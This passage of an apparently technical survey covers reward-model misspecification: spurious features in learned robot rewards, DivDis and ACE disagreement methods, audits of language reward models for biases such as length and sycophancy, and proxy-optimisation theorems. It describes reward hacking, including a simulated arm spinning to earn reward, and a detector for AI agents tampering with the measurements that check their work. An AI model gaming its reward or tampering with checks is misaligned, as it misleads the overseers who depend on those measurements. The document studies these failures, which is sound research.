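| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | −47.2 | 248.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 94.3% | – | – | −747.1 | 178.6 |

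In all four tasks, the learned reward gave the failing policy a higher score than the successful one, so poor optimisation does not explain these failures. In Reacher, for example, the learned reward gave 45.0 to the policy trained on it and 3.4 to the policy trained on the true reward.

The high-scoring Reacher arm folds up and spins. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force the motors use, but the reward model also received the joint angles, target position and rotation speed. Faster rotation went with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. If that weight is 0.1 and training speeds range from −5 to 5, speed changes the score by at most one point among the training examples, which does little harm. But a policy that learns to spin at a speed of 100 gains ten points at every step, which can outweigh everything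 it loses by missing the target. A feature that only sometimes accompanies the label can therefore become a damaging stand-in for it if the policy can push the feature far beyond its training range.

Removing such nuisance features from the input helped a great deal in Reacher, and performance fell almost linearly as the researchers put them back. Held-out accuracy also improved slightly without them, so the data contained some evidence that they didn't matter. Removal did not help in Feeding, because the model's error there involved a relevant feature, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which would not be on any list of irrelevant inputs to remove.

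Withholding a relevant input from a reward model can also cause another feature to stand in for it. In one configuration of Feeding, a policy trained with a reward model that received all the relevant features succeeded 97% of the time. When the researchers withheld the food's location from the reward model, success fell to 4%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward also lacked the food's location but succeeded 99% of the time, so only the reward model needed it.

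More comparisons did not reliably solve the problem. Increasing the number of pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised success in Feeding from 6% to 60%, but only from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0% to 1% in Itch Scratching. A good scratch combines contact, movement and limited force, and the network failed to learn this combination even though its inputs contained all the information needed. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a ready-made feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched.

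The one exception was HalfCheetah, where a simulated animal has to run. The learned reward scored the worse policy higher after training on 780 pairs, but correctly scored the better one higher after 52,326. The true reward in that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the model received as an input. The policy trained on the learned reward still performed poorly, but this time because of the learning algorithm.

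Accuracy on held-out pairs was a poor guide to how well the policies would perform. Tien and colleagues simulated a rater who makes occasional mistakes, mostly on close calls, so that just under 3% of the labels were wrong. The resulting policies were much worse than with a perfect rater, but held-out accuracy was just as high. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%. The researchers also compared a larger and a smaller reward model with the true reward. The larger one was closer to it on behaviour like that in the training pairs, but further from it on the behaviour that the policy went on to produce.

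Two brief attempts at a remedy did not work. Penalising the policy for moving away from the training behaviour made matters worse, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too. Collecting new comparisons of the policy's own behaviour over 50 rounds should in principle expose a spinning arm, but performance remained poor.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks to study the same failure. "Offline" means that the comparisons come from stored behaviour, so the reward model never receives feedback on what the policy does later. In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. In a good recording, the agent walks to the goal and stops there, so still water accompanies success, but the water also settles if the agent stops anywhere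 else. In the other three tasks, the goal is nearly always in one place during training, or the key the agent has to fetch is nearly always yellow, and the test removes the pattern.

The outcome varied from run to run. On a water task with lava in the way, standard preference learning from 300 comparisons earned an average of 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Some runs learned to reward reaching the goal, and others learned to reward still water. In a separate set of 25 runs, six failed. The labels did not determine the reward, so chance differences between runs decided which one each run learned. Every failed run used still water as a stand-in for the goal, but whether a given run would do so was unpredictable.

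The researchers' own method, IMPEC, also asks 300 questions but chooses half of them more selectively. It picks the recording whose rank would most reduce the reward model's uncertainty, asks the rater enough questions to place it in an ordered list, and then infers how it compares with the rest of the list. If A beats B and B beats C, nobody has to compare A with C. IMPEC averaged 17.7 on the lava task, with a standard deviation of 2.0, and failed in two of 25 runs instead of six. The evidence for an improvement is modest. A difference that large between failure counts would arise by chance about 8% of the time, and no method did well when the agent had to find a particular door. Standard training also improved with more data. It still failed in some runs with 900 comparisons, but with 1,500 it was about as steady as IMPEC. Chen and colleagues kept label errors rare, and a careless rater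 may do more harm to a method that builds long chains of inferences from single answers.

### Two features that explain every label

The recordings in the control tasks contained at least a few exceptions, but researchers can also remove every exception. Suppose a training set consists of smiling faces with the word "happy" printed across them and unsmiling faces with the word "sad". A classifier that relies on the word and one that relies on the expression would both make no training errors. Only an example in which the word and expression conflict, such as a smiling face marked "sad", can distinguish them.

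Simple geometry gives an idea of which feature wins. Take a language model that has to separate Spanish computer code from English prose. Suppose it represents each passage as a list of numbers, to which Spanish adds a vector a and English subtracts it, while code adds a vector b and prose subtracts it. Spanish code then sits at a + b and English prose at −a − b. A simple linear classifier scores passages along the line between these two averages, so its weights point in the direction a + b. A passage of Spanish prose sits at a − b, and its score is

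(a − b)·(a + b) = |a|² − |b|²

The sign of the score depends only on which vector is longer. If language shifts the representation by 3 units and code shifts it by 2, Spanish prose scores 9 − 4 = 5 and is put in the same class as Spanish code. The labels fit both features equally well, so the preference for language comes from the representation the model already had. If the two vectors are equally long, the score is zero and favors neither class. Dasgupta and colleagues found the same in their cue-conflict condition with points on a plane, where neither coordinate is easier to learn and accuracy was exactly at chance. The formula is only a rough guide when a whole network is trained, because training also changes the representations.

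In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) used Waterbirds, a dataset of images of birds pasted onto backgrounds, in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. They removed the exceptions from the training set, so that the background predicted the kind of bird perfectly, then tested an ordinary classifier on all four combinations of bird and background. It was right only 7% of the time on its worst combination, because it had learned to identify the birds by their backgrounds. Two methods designed for weaker correlations raised this figure to 26.5% and 47.1%, still worse than guessing. These methods give more weight to the exceptions, and the training set no longer had any.

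In medical images, a feature can accompany the label without anyone having arranged it. In one large collection of chest X-rays, many patients with pneumothorax already have a thin chest drain, which treats the condition. Lee and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier separated pneumothorax patients with a drain from patients without the condition with an AUC of 0.90. The AUC fell to 0.72 for pneumothorax patients without a drain, who most need the diagnosis.

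### Training classifiers to disagree

Since both rules fit the labels, Lee and colleagues train a network to learn both. Their method, DivDis, uses one shared network with two or more final layers, or *heads*, each making its own prediction. It needs labelled photographs, in which the two features always match, and unlabelled ones, in which they sometimes conflict. Training minimizes the sum of two main penalties. The first is the usual loss, which penalizes each head for predicting the labels incorrectly. The second applies to the unlabelled photographs and grows with the *mutual information* between the heads, which measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's.

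Suppose the unlabelled faces include every combination of expression and word in equal numbers. If both heads use the word, they always agree, and their mutual information is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. If one head uses the word and the other uses the expression, their predictions are independent and their mutual information is zero. Rewarding disagreement would not work as well, because the second head could still use the word and give the opposite answer to the first every time. Their mutual information would again be 0.69, so the penalty rules this out. An optional third penalty keeps each head from giving every unlabelled photograph the same answer.

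Somebody still has to choose a head, which takes information that the training labels do not contain. Lee and colleagues suggest three sources:

- labels for the few photographs on which the heads disagree most
- labels for a random sample of the new photographs, which is less efficient because the heads agree on many of them
- a heat map of the image regions each head uses, so that a person can see which head looks at the face and which at the word

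In a test with pairs of small pictures, a single label for a well-chosen example was enough to identify the right head. The main experiments used 16. The table gives the accuracy in each task's worst combination of label and accompanying feature:

| Label | Feature that always accompanied it in training | Ordinary training | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of bird | Water or land in the background | 7.0% | 82.4% |
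| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| Rated as attractive | Smile | 41.1% | 68.5% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another | Words such as "no" and "never" | 22.8% | 71.5% |

Ordinary training did not use the unlabelled photographs or the 16 labels, so part of the gap comes from the extra information. But the labels alone do not explain the gap. When the researchers trained two separate networks in the ordinary way on Waterbirds and used labels to pick the better one, it reached only 36.0%, because both had learned much the same rule. On Waterbirds and a collection of celebrity faces, DivDis with four labels, used only to choose between two rules it had already learned, also outperformed two methods that used 128 labels for further training.

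DivDis helped less on real data. On the chest X-rays, it raised the AUC for patients without drains from 0.717 to 0.737. It was also less effective at finding features that are hard to learn. In one test, each example combined a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a small colour photograph, all of which matched the label. A network with four heads reached 99.4% accuracy for the digits (upper limit 99.7%), 75.1% for the house numbers (89.7%), 66.1% for the clothing (77.4%) and 53.4% for the colour photographs (68.7%). Guessing gives 50%, so a developer who wanted a head that used the photographs would have had no good one to choose.

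### How often the features have to conflict

DivDis works best if the two features are independent in the unlabelled data, which means that they conflict half the time when the classes are balanced. If only 10% of the unlabelled faces had the wrong word, the correct pair of heads would agree on 90% of the faces. Their mutual information would then be 0.37 nats, and DivDis would penalise them for it.

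To avoid this problem, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) proposed ACE in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. ACE also trains several heads on the same labels, but it trains them to disagree only on selected examples. The developer sets a lower limit on how often the features conflict. With two heads, a limit of 10% and 1,000 unlabelled photographs, ACE picks the 50 photographs most likely to be called "happy" by the first head and "sad" by the second, and another 50 for the reverse. It trains the heads towards those answers and applies no disagreement penalty to the other 900. The selection changes during training, and the limit rises gradually from zero, so the heads start with a few clear conflicts.

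Small initial differences between the heads therefore grow into different rules. The correct pair of heads can bring the penalty to zero whenever the true rate of conflict is at or above the limit. The correct pair can bring DivDis's penalty to zero only at the rate where the features are independent, and that of a third method, D-BAT, only if the features conflict in every unlabelled example.

Daniels and colleagues compared the three methods on six datasets while varying the rate of conflict from 10% to 100%. The results mostly followed the theory. DivDis did best at 50% and D-BAT at 100%. ACE with a limit of 10% beat the other methods when 10% of the examples conflicted. With a limit of 50%, it beat them when at least half conflicted, but did badly below that because it forced the heads to disagree on photographs where the word and the expression matched. A developer who doesn't know the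 rate could raise the limit until the loss on held-out data gets worse. The researchers found that this change in loss was a strong signal on artificial datasets and a weaker one on realistic ones, but they chose their cut-off knowing the true rates.

Another problem with D-BAT is that it trains its heads one after another, which works only if the first head relies on a single feature. When neither feature is much easier to learn than the other, the first head learns a blend of both, and the second has no clear rule to disagree with. Ordinary training on two equally easy features can therefore produce a classifier that follows neither consistently.

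ACE also worked when the training set contained some exceptions. On the original Waterbirds dataset, the researchers measured how well one head recognised the bird and the other the background:

| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, in the worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, limit of 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

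The two methods were about equally good at recognising the bird, but ACE separated it from the background much more cleanly. That matters if nobody knows in advance which feature the labels were about. However, disagreement between heads does not guarantee that each has learned a meaningful rule. Daniels and colleagues warn that a head can satisfy both ACE and DivDis by using an unrelated feature to disagree, as long as it still predicts the training labels. These methods can expose a stand-in for the intended feature and let people choose between the two, but only if the unlabelled data contain examples where they conflict and one of the heads has found the intended feature.

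Sometimes a developer can make that choice without any new labels. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on detecting when an AI agent has tampered with the measurements used to check its work. In the trusted training examples, good measurements always accompany a good outcome. In the untrusted examples, about 10% of the cases with good measurements are the result of tampering. The agent never tampers when the outcome is good, so whenever the measurements and the outcome conflict, the measurements are good and the outcome is bad. The head that answers "bad" in those cases must be the one that tracks the outcome. ACE used no measurements from the untrusted examples. On one of two datasets, it came within one percentage point of the best specialised detector. On the other, it did worse than that detector but clearly beat the simpler ones.

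## Audits of language reward models

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers decided in advance which feature to vary. Someone auditing a finished reward model has no list of the features that affect its scores, and cannot get one from the preference labels. But an auditor can score any text, including texts that nobody would write, and compare the scores of texts that differ in a chosen way.

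### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Christian and colleagues give a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", have it score every token in its vocabulary as an answer, and sort the tokens by score. This finds the model's highest-rated one-token answer without anyone having to guess it first. In earlier work with this method, they compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

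To see whether this pattern was general, they examined ten leading public reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama. They used a psychology dictionary of words about *agency*, the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills"), and *communion*, relationships with others ("friends", "love"). Each model ranked these words as answers to 54 questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

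When scoring words for the best thing, Llama models ranked agency words higher than Gemma models did, and Gemma models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the rankings follow a bell curve, a random ranking from the higher group is above one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The Llama models favored agency words only in comparison with the Gemma models. Their ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma models.

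The reversal matters because a model could give certain words high scores regardless of the question. In a second dictionary, which covers moral terms, Llama models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma models did, both as the best thing and as the worst. This may reflect a general tendency to score such words highly, so it is weaker evidence of a difference in values than the results for agency and communion.

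The same difference appears in the language models these reward models were built from. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that a small Llama and a small Gemma model give to the same words as answers. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, in both the instruction-tuned versions and the earlier versions that had only been pretrained.

They also looked for the words that most distinguish the two models, without using a dictionary. The ratio of the two probabilities is a poor guide, because it can be enormous for a word that neither model would ever use. They therefore weighted it by how likely the word is. If Gemma gives a word the probability p and Llama gives it q, the score is

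½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

If two models give a word probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion, its log ratio is 6.9 but its weighted score is almost zero. A word with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 has a weighted score of 0.35. For the question about the greatest thing ever, the most characteristic word was "Freedom" for Llama and, apart from a formatting mark, "Love" for Gemma. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

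### Evidence that the preference is inherited

Public reward models differ in many ways besides the base model, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and used the same preference pairs and settings for both. With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. During training, the Gemma version's scores rose for agency words such as "choice", while the Llama version's scores rose for communion words such as "families".

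A second collection allowed tests with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. The gap shrank as the data increased, and closing it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. It made little difference which collection the pairs came from.

These runs are good evidence for inheritance because both reward models learned from the same labels, so they should agree if raters' choices alone determined the scores. The difference also existed before any preference training, and training reduced it. This resembles the linear model described earlier, in which a feature that never differs within a pair keeps its starting weight. Raters' choices probably seldom depend on whether freedom is better than love, so the labels provide little signal to change a bias in either direction.

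A rival explanation is that the two base models learn different things from the same pairs because they represent text differently. If so, the gap should grow during training, but the gap between Llama and Gemma shrank. A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen, however, favoured communion words even more than Gemma did, and its gap with the others seemed to widen during training on Skywork. That gap still had not closed after training on about 100,000 pairs from the second collection. Qwen's preference may therefore be partly inherited and partly the result of how the model responds to the training data.

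A gap also remains in reward models that another team built from Llama and Gemma with more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may preserve its preferences too, so the gap does not show that large amounts of data fail to remove inherited preferences. Christian and colleagues say that separating the effects of the method and the amount of data would take more targeted experiments. Christian and colleagues' training method also changes only a small set of added weights, so training the whole network might overwrite more of the starting model.

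"Inherited from pretraining" is also slightly too narrow a description of the matched runs. Their reward models started from instruction-tuned models, which developers had continued to train after pretraining. The pretrained versions show the same pattern, which suggests that the difference began in pretraining, but the later training may have strengthened or weakened it.

The researchers name several other limits. One-word answers suit only a few kinds of question, though it is some reassurance that longer answers found by an automated search in their earlier work showed similar patterns. Comparing models with different vocabularies takes care. The researchers trained only small models themselves and followed only agency and communion through training. The method does not show how a preference passes from the base model to the reward model. It also does not establish which preference is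 right, since raters themselves might well disagree about freedom and love.

### What an answer earns without its question

One-word answers cannot show how a reward model treats length, organisation or evasiveness, so auditors need other methods to study such features, which matter in ordinary chatbot answers. One method is to measure how much a score depends on the question. Each pair of answers normally appears in the training data with only one question, so a reward model can reduce its loss by learning which kinds of answer people tend to prefer, without using the question.

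In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how much a reward model's scores depend on the question. They took pairs of answers from two datasets used to train QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, and rescored each pair with questions drawn at random from the same data. The gaps between the two answers' scores stayed centred on their original values. If one answer about tax law scores three points higher than another, most of that gap should disappear when the question is about baking, because neither answer is useful for that question.

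Mao and colleagues turn this idea into a measurement by dividing the gap for each pair into two parts:

score gap = prompt-free gap + prompt-related gap

The prompt-free gap depends only on the two answers and stays the same whatever the question. To find it, a program searches for the number d that satisfies

average over questions of σ(score gap − d) = ½

where σ is the function that turns a gap into a probability. In other words, once the program has subtracted d, the remaining gap favours neither answer on average. Suppose the first answer leads by 3 points with its own question and by 2 and 1 points with two other questions. If all three questions count equally, d is 2, because σ(1), σ(0) and σ(−1) average exactly one half. Two of the original 3 points therefore had nothing to do with the question.

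Each question has a weight that reflects how likely it was to produce those two answers, so a question about baking gets little weight when the answers concern tax law. The calculation requires scoring the same answers repeatedly, but it doesn't require a second reward model.

Mao and colleagues checked the method on a dataset deliberately skewed so that the longer answer won in 80% of pairs. During ordinary training, the prompt-free gap rose quickly in pairs where the longer answer had won and fell in pairs where the shorter one had won, because the reward model was learning to favour length regardless of the question.

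In another test, the researchers added altered copies of some answer pairs to the training data. Each copy had an extra instruction in the question and the opposite preference. For example, if the longer answer had originally won, the new question asked for the shortest possible response, so the shorter answer was now preferred. A reward model that took account of the question could learn from both versions. But ordinary training produced a model that, in the part of its score that did not depend on the question, favoured the answers raters had originally rejected. Its average accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models score the better answer higher, was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for a model trained only on the original pairs.

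The split shows that something about the answers affects the score, but it does not identify the feature. In the skewed dataset, length stood out because Mao and colleagues had sorted the pairs by length. They note that on ordinary preference data, the prompt-free part may not correspond to any obvious feature. A large prompt-free gap is not always a mistake, because a clear, grammatical answer may deserve a higher score than a garbled one under almost any question. They also warn that a real reward model's score may not divide neatly into two parts that sum to the whole, so they use the prompt-free gap to choose training examples and do not treat the remainder as a corrected score.

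### Regression on a list of features

Naming the feature requires a list of candidates. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024), an early audit that used such a list, studied two small reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. One was trained on three collections of comparisons, and the other on those plus a fourth, Anthropic's 160,800 pairs about helpful and harmless answers. Comparing the two models shows roughly what the fourth collection changed.

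The researchers had GPT-4 mark whether each text in the fourth collection had each of 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what the collection was meant to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and a positive tone, were features that a reward model might pick up by accident. They then fitted a regression that explains each score as a sum:

score = baseline for the question + weight of each feature that the text has

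A weight estimates how much the score changes when a feature is present and the other features on the list stay the same. The weight of harmlessness was −0.85 in the model without the fourth collection and 2.09 in the model with it, where scores ran from −8.5 to 6.2. The weight of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The pairs in the fourth collection, which were about harmlessness, therefore had a large effect on the weight of that feature, and they reduced the preference for eloquence without removing it.

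The second model still disagreed with the human label on 26% of the pairs, including 8% that the first model had ranked correctly. The reward model may not have been wrong in all of these cases. When GPT-4's marks favoured one text, they matched the human label for 86% of the pairs that both reward models got right, but for only 34% of those that both got wrong. GPT-4's marks showed no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness for 73% of all pairs, which suggests that many of the labels were nearly arbitrary.

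A regression also cannot show that a feature *causes* a higher score. If eloquent answers tend to be more accurate and the list of features omits accuracy, the weight on eloquence will include the effect of accuracy. Revel and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. Agreement with the human labels fell by three percentage points. When rewriting made a preferred text less positive or a rejected text more positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose by 12–13%. The effect is small, but it is better evidence of causation than the regression weight alone because the experiment changed the texts.

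The larger limitation is that the method relies on a list of features. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no systematic way to find accidental features, and that different language models sometimes mark the same text differently.

### Searching for features that nobody has listed

Newer audits have language models propose the features. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) write each proposal as a small program that answers true or false for any text, such as "contains more than five list items". The search works as follows:

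1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns.
2. A second model checks that each program does what its description promises, and the first repairs those that fail.
3. The programs run on all the examples, and a statistical test looks for patterns associated with a label. A pattern must pass the test on one part of the data and again on another.
4. For patterns that also seem to sway the trained model's predictions, a language model edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. If the model's probability for the associated label falls, the model was relying on the pattern.

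A model may ignore a pattern that is clear in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava tested two classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns in the data, one classifier relied on nine and the other on six. Neither relied on one of the strongest patterns, in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no".

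For film reviews, the search found words that predicted the label well, but removing them while preserving the meaning hardly changed the predictions. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this because words of praise are part of what makes a review positive. In a check of 100 edited examples from the sentence task, 94 still had the correct label.

They then applied the first three steps to RewardBench 2, a later version of the public test for reward models. The patterns that distinguished better from worse answers varied by subject:

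| Part of the test | Pattern associated with the label |
|---|---|
| Safety | Apologetic refusals, which were always the preferred answer |
| Focus | Length and formatting, mostly in the rejected answers |
| Factuality | Headings |
| Mathematics | An opening in the style of a teacher |
| Precise instructions | None of 95 candidates |

Ravuru and Srivastava describe these as known reward-model biases, but this part of their study examined only the test's labels, not a reward model. An apologetic refusal may also be the right answer to a dangerous request, just as praise belongs in a positive review. Still, the table shows that a reward model could get some of these comparisons right from superficial features alone, so a high score on the test is weak evidence that the model responds to quality. The method also misses anything a short program cannot detect, such as a condescending tone, which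 may explain the lack of results for precise instructions.

*RewardExplainer*, by He, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes features in ordinary language and tests the descriptions on the reward model. It starts with two answers that the reward model has scored. A smaller language model, the explainer, suggests what the higher-scoring answer has that the other lacks, for instance a friendlier opening. Another model adds the friendlier opening to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the lower-scoring answer's score rises and the other's falls, the explanation passes. The explanations that pass and some that fail become training examples for the explainer, to improve its suggestions.

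He and colleagues compared the trained explainers with GPT-4o and with an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. The table shows the share of explanations that passed in both directions, using the best of three explainers for each reward model:

| Reward model | Fixed list | GPT-4o | Trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21.1% | 35.6% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 23.1% | 35.0% | 41.4% |
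| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 45.3% |

The open-ended explanations did much better than the fixed list, which suggests that broad attributes miss much of what affects scores. But even the best explainer failed more than half the time, so a plausible explanation of a reward model's choice is of little use until someone tests it.

To look for general biases, the researchers generated explanations for 50 pairs of answers scored by RM-Mistral-7B, discarded those that failed the test and grouped the rest. They identified six patterns that might raise scores without improving an answer:

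- padding
- polished or prestigious wording
- repeating details from the user's question
- covering more than the user asked about
- assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

Some of these involve very small changes, such as replacing "can" with "should" to make a sentence about a model's expected accuracy more assertive.

These patterns are better treated as hypotheses than as fixed preferences. The same study found that RM-Mistral-7B favours direct answers with little unnecessary commentary, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for padding. Assertive wording also conflicts with statements of uncertainty. The reward model may favour each in different contexts, but 50 pairs are too few to identify those contexts. The selection also relied on a language model to classify patterns as unrelated to quality.

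*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes another automated search, in which a language model proposes possible biases and refines them over several rounds. The paper reports that this works better than generating many guesses at once and keeping the best. The search recovered known biases and found new ones. Skywork-V2-8B, a leading public reward model, often wrongly favoured answers with made-up content or with redundant spacing, which few people would have thought to test for.

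### Whether people wanted the feature

Many of these supposed biases may be what the raters wanted. People may find a numbered list easier to follow, for example, or prefer long answers for the extra detail. Examining the reward model alone cannot show whether raters wanted the features it favors.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compare reward models with people on pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. They studied length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness and *sycophancy*, which is excessive agreement with the user. For each feature, they collected 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They paired the two rewrites, so that a difference in score was less likely to come from GPT-4o's general style. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided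 which answer was better.

The researchers report *skew*, the share of pairs in which a reward model scores the exaggerated version higher, and *miscalibration*, the share in which the reward model and the human majority choose different answers. They tested four reward models, built on Llama and Gemma and trained on the same Skywork data, and three commercial chatbots acting as judges.

The results support the objection for structure but count against it for jargon and vagueness. The reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people usually preferred it too, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of pairs. The 89.5% figure alone would therefore overstate the bias. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than choosing at random.

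On sycophancy, reward models and people chose the agreeable version at similar rates but disagreed on about 40% of individual pairs, which shows why both figures are necessary. The reward models had learned roughly how often people prefer agreement, but not in which pairs they prefer it. The chatbot judges differed from people even in the overall rate, choosing the sycophantic answer in about 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

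Skew can exaggerate a bias because it counts which version scores higher and ignores by how much. Suppose raters choose the answer with jargon 54% of the time when everything else is equal. A reward model that fits them perfectly scores that answer only 0.16 points higher, which corresponds to a 54% chance that a rater prefers it. But it does so in every such pair, so its skew is 100%. This effect cannot explain the results for jargon, however, because a model that always scored jargon higher would disagree with those raters on fewer than half of the pairs, and the real reward models disagreed on more than half.

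Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the training data. Annotators had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. In the edited pairs, where little else differed, people chose structured answers more often than annotators had in the training data, and answers with jargon less often. One likely reason for the difference in jargon is that the annotators were choosing expert answers that happened to contain technical terms, which made jargon a stand-in for expertise. Across the five features, a feature's presence had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices on the edited pairs and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

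Comparing the models with people only partly answers the objection. The judges were mostly online workers in the United States and Britain, not the annotators who had labelled the training data, and the two groups may have had different preferences. With 100 pairs per feature, a disagreement rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and the researchers acknowledge that their human judgements may be noisy. All the questions were in English. Each allowed only one reply, so the results provide little evidence about flattery that builds up over a conversation. The edits also affect what the test measures. The longer answers contained redundant phrases, so a dislike of them does not show that people dislike useful detail.

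A confident tone can also sway the judges, as it can raters, and the comparison would then count a reward model's preference for that tone as correct. Questions with known answers partly avoid this problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models mainly on reasoning and knowledge questions, so it could relate each bias to accuracy. It found persistent problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, even in the model that then led the RewardBench 2 rankings. It also found that scores depended on the order of the answers and on whether the text resembled particular language models' style.

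## What happens when later inputs are optimised against the gap

An audit measures how a reward model scores texts that researchers chose. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the texts and training favours those with high scores. A scoring error that affects few answers in the training data can therefore affect most of the answers the policy eventually gives.

### How a rare error becomes common

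Suppose a reward model scores answers well, except that it ranks any answer with an invented reference above every answer without one. The model that writes the answers invents references in 1% of them. In a test on random pairs of these answers, only about 2% of the pairs include an invented reference, so the reward model can still get 98% of its predictions right. But if developers generate 100 answers to a question and keep the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 has an invented reference, and the answer they keep will then have one too.

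Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best trade-off between score and penalty gives each answer a probability of

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(k × score)

where k is larger when the penalty is weaker. If all the other answers have equal scores, the share with invented references is 1% when k is 0, 11% when k is 0.5, 60% when k is 1 and more than 99% when k is 2. The reward model is the same in all four cases.

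This is an example of *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward while moving away from what it was meant to measure. A policy can also push a feature far beyond its range in the training data, as the simulated arm did when it learned to spin instead of touching its target.

### A theorem about uncounted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when a goal leaves something out. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The person gives a robot a simplified goal, the *proxy*, which counts only some of them. More exactly:

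- A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one per attribute, and each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The person's utility rises with every attribute.
- A state is possible only if its cost stays within a fixed limit, and the cost also rises with every attribute.
- The proxy depends on fewer than L attributes and rises with each one it counts.

The robot moves the world through possible states, raising the proxy as close to its maximum as it can. The theorem is that if this process converges to a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its minimum.

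The proof is by contradiction. If the final state left an uncounted attribute above its minimum, the robot could lower that attribute slightly, which would free resources without changing the proxy. It could then use those resources to increase a counted attribute and raise the proxy. The proxy was therefore not at its maximum, so the robot could not have settled there. The robot thus reduces uncounted attributes to their minimum even if the proxy doesn't penalise them.

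Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a small example with two attributes. Neth calls them happiness and beauty, but they could also be the completeness x and conciseness y of an answer. Neither can fall below zero, the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the person's utility is x + y. If the proxy counts only completeness, one possible route from a modest starting point is:

| Stage | Completeness (counted) | Conciseness (uncounted) | Person's utility |
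|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Spare resources used up | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Some conciseness given up | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first, the proxy and the person's utility rise together. Once the spare resources run out, each further gain in completeness adds less utility than the resulting loss of conciseness removes. Utility peaks at 6.64, with both attributes at 3.32, but the proxy doesn't reward the robot for stopping near that point.

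The person in this example still ends up slightly better off than at the start. If both attributes had started at 3, the robot would have reached the same final state and lowered the utility from 6 to 4.25. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that optimising a proxy does harm. A second theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives conditions under which utility eventually falls below any chosen level. Roughly, the conditions are that moving far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or bad state, and that at least one uncounted attribute can fall low enough.

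Neth objects that these conditions exclude any situation with a limit to how bad things can get, and that an attribute may reach its minimum before much harm is done. Neth suggests a simpler test. If every possible state with a given uncounted attribute at its minimum is worse than today's, then optimising the proxy to the end must make things worse. A start at 3 and 3 meets this condition, but a start at 2 and 2 does not.

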